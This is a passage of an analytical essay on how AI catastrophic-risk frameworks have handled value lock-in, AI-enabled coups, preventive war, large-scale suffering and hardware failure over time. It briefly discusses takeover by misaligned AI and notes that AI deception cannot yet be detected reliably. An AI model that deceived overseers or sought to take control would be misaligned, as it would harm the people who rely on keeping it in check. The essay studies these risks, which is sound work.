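The new sorting rule is a more likely cause of this second demotion than the definition of catastrophe, which had not become any narrower. The 2022 paper listed hazards, and a population that can no longer govern itself is a hazard. The 2023 overview listed sources of risk, so it had to explain why people would hand over so much to machines, and it gave competition as the reason.

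### Lock-in and the concentration of power

The early lists included two kinds of permanently bad future, a world dictatorship and a humanity confined to Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger thought the dictatorship might begin with a government using AI to unite the world by force, arguing that only a world government could prevent terrorism or more dangerous AI. The government might not need very advanced AI, since narrow AI could give the secret service of a nuclear superpower a decisive advantage. They expected such a society to be fragile, so it could collapse.

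The 2020 report excluded such futures, but Hendrycks and Mazeika restored them in 2022 as value lock-in. Their version also covered people who get stuck, even without a tyrant, in a bad arrangement that resists every attempt to change it. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues classified lock-in under malicious use.

Concentration of power then became a separate subject. In 2025, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, examined how a small group could use AI to seize power. The same year, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gave power concentration and value lock-in separate headings and classed both as risks that accumulate. That classification fits a company that slowly buys up an economy better than it fits a coup, which may be over in a day.

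*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) covers a sudden seizure of power under "catastrophic aligned AGI misuse", in which a person or group gains control of AGI and uses it to dominate the world for malevolent ends. The AI does exactly what its controllers want. Since the controllers could also be the AI's developers, this category is one of the closest recent equivalents of Yampolskiy's malevolent design.

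Their list of five risks also includes a new form of AI-driven war, *preventive war*, in which a country attacks a rival to stop it from obtaining AGI. The attack could happen even if AGI wouldn't give the rival a decisive advantage, as long as the country's leaders believed it would. The danger is greater if the rival can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

Fear of permanent tyranny can encourage people to take other risks. Supporters of a race to AGI often argue that their country must win because an authoritarian rival might otherwise dominate the world permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this reasoning as a game. Each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters, and with this order racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

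Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AI first makes several catastrophes more likely even for the winner, including nuclear conflict and takeover by misaligned AI, and that the winner may not gain complete domination. A country's choice to race also makes its rivals more likely to race. If they are right, people who fear a permanent dictatorship should try to negotiate limits on AI rather than race to build it first.

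This route probably returned because wider definitions of catastrophe included it again and because a few companies and governments came to control the most capable systems. It is much easier to worry about who controls an existing technology than about who might control a hypothetical superintelligence.

### Suffering on a vast scale

None of the main frameworks has a category for suffering on a vast scale, which some writers call *s-risk*. Turchin and Denkenberger explicitly excluded it, although they also described an AI whose creator programs it to torture people. The 2020 report excludes it too, because it counts only extinction. The closest entry in the early catalogues was Bostrom's mind crime, in which an AI mistreats the minds it simulates.

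Some newer definitions leave room for suffering. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, define AI existential safety as the prevention of risks whose moral significance is at least comparable to that of human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an outcome as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Enough suffering would meet either standard, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't include it among their five risks.

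The nearest category is "AI welfare and rights" in *The AI risk repository*, which covers the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. It accounts for less than 1% of the risks in the database, and only two of the 74 documents discuss it, one from 2016 and one from 2025. *The AI risk repository* says it deserves attention until people can confidently rule out sentience in advanced AI. That seems reasonable, but the category covers only part of the problem, because an AI could also cause enormous suffering among people or animals.

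A likely reason for the omission is that nobody knows how to test whether software can suffer. The subject is also associated with science fiction. Turchin and Denkenberger mention "Roko's Basilisk", the idea that a future AI might torture people who did not do enough to create it, though they say this can't happen unless many people take the idea seriously. Critch and Krueger had warned that such associations could make researchers avoid a serious subject. Still, a safety team that can't yet detect deception reliably has some justification for working on that first.

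### How well do the four explanations work?

Implausibility explains why frameworks dropped the alien signal and the cosmic ray, but it explains few of the other changes. Nearly every framework kept loss of control, although many experts think it very unlikely. Economic displacement fell in rank even though it requires fewer assumptions than most of the routes above it.

In 2020, Critch and Krueger gave their definition of catastrophe as a reason for excluding some routes. But a wider definition doesn't guarantee that a route will return. Critch and Russell's definition covers any harm to a whole society, which should include permanent dictatorship. Yet *The AI risk repository* codes their paper as covering only four of its 24 kinds of risk, and concentration of power is not one of them.

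In 2025, researchers were writing about AI-enabled coups, while OpenAI revised its framework to track only risks that it could measure and did not include concentration of power. The need for testing may explain the difference, because a researcher can describe a coup without saying how to test for one, but a company that may have to stop a release needs a definite result. Another possible reason is that a company might prefer not to classify its own power as a danger.

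Changes in technology explain why the later frameworks treat brain emulation differently from the early lists, and they explain much of the change in how self-modification is treated. Of the explanations, this one is the most likely to stop applying, because a new kind of AI could make an old route relevant again.

### Should any dropped route return?

The argument for restoring brain emulation is that AI may speed up neuroscience, so uploading could become possible sooner than the current state of the research suggests. People would then have to decide whether humanity survives if only digital copies remain, a question that Critch and Krueger left open. It would be better to discuss this before anyone copies a brain. But there is nothing to test or regulate yet, and an empty main category would take attention away from dangers that already exist. For now, monitoring the research would probably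 be enough.

There is a stronger case for restoring hardware accidents, especially in combination with a less exotic version of halting. An AI doesn't have to rule the world for its sudden failure to be dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that industries that once worked without computers are coming to depend on them completely, and that a shutdown could leave people without food, heating or medicine. If many power stations, hospitals and food suppliers relied on the same AI, a hardware fault could stop them all at once. This would be neither misuse nor misalignment, because nobody would have misused the system and its goals might be good. Turchin and Denkenberger also report that computer errors have been a main cause of nuclear near misses.

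This route is worth restoring to governments' lists at least, since a company can test whether its AI fails but not whether a country could cope without it. The arguments against a separate category are that engineers already plan for equipment failures, people usually recover from them, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis covers failures that spread from one system to another. But recovery depends on whether people still have the skills and equipment to manage without AI, and they may lose both if it works well for long enough.
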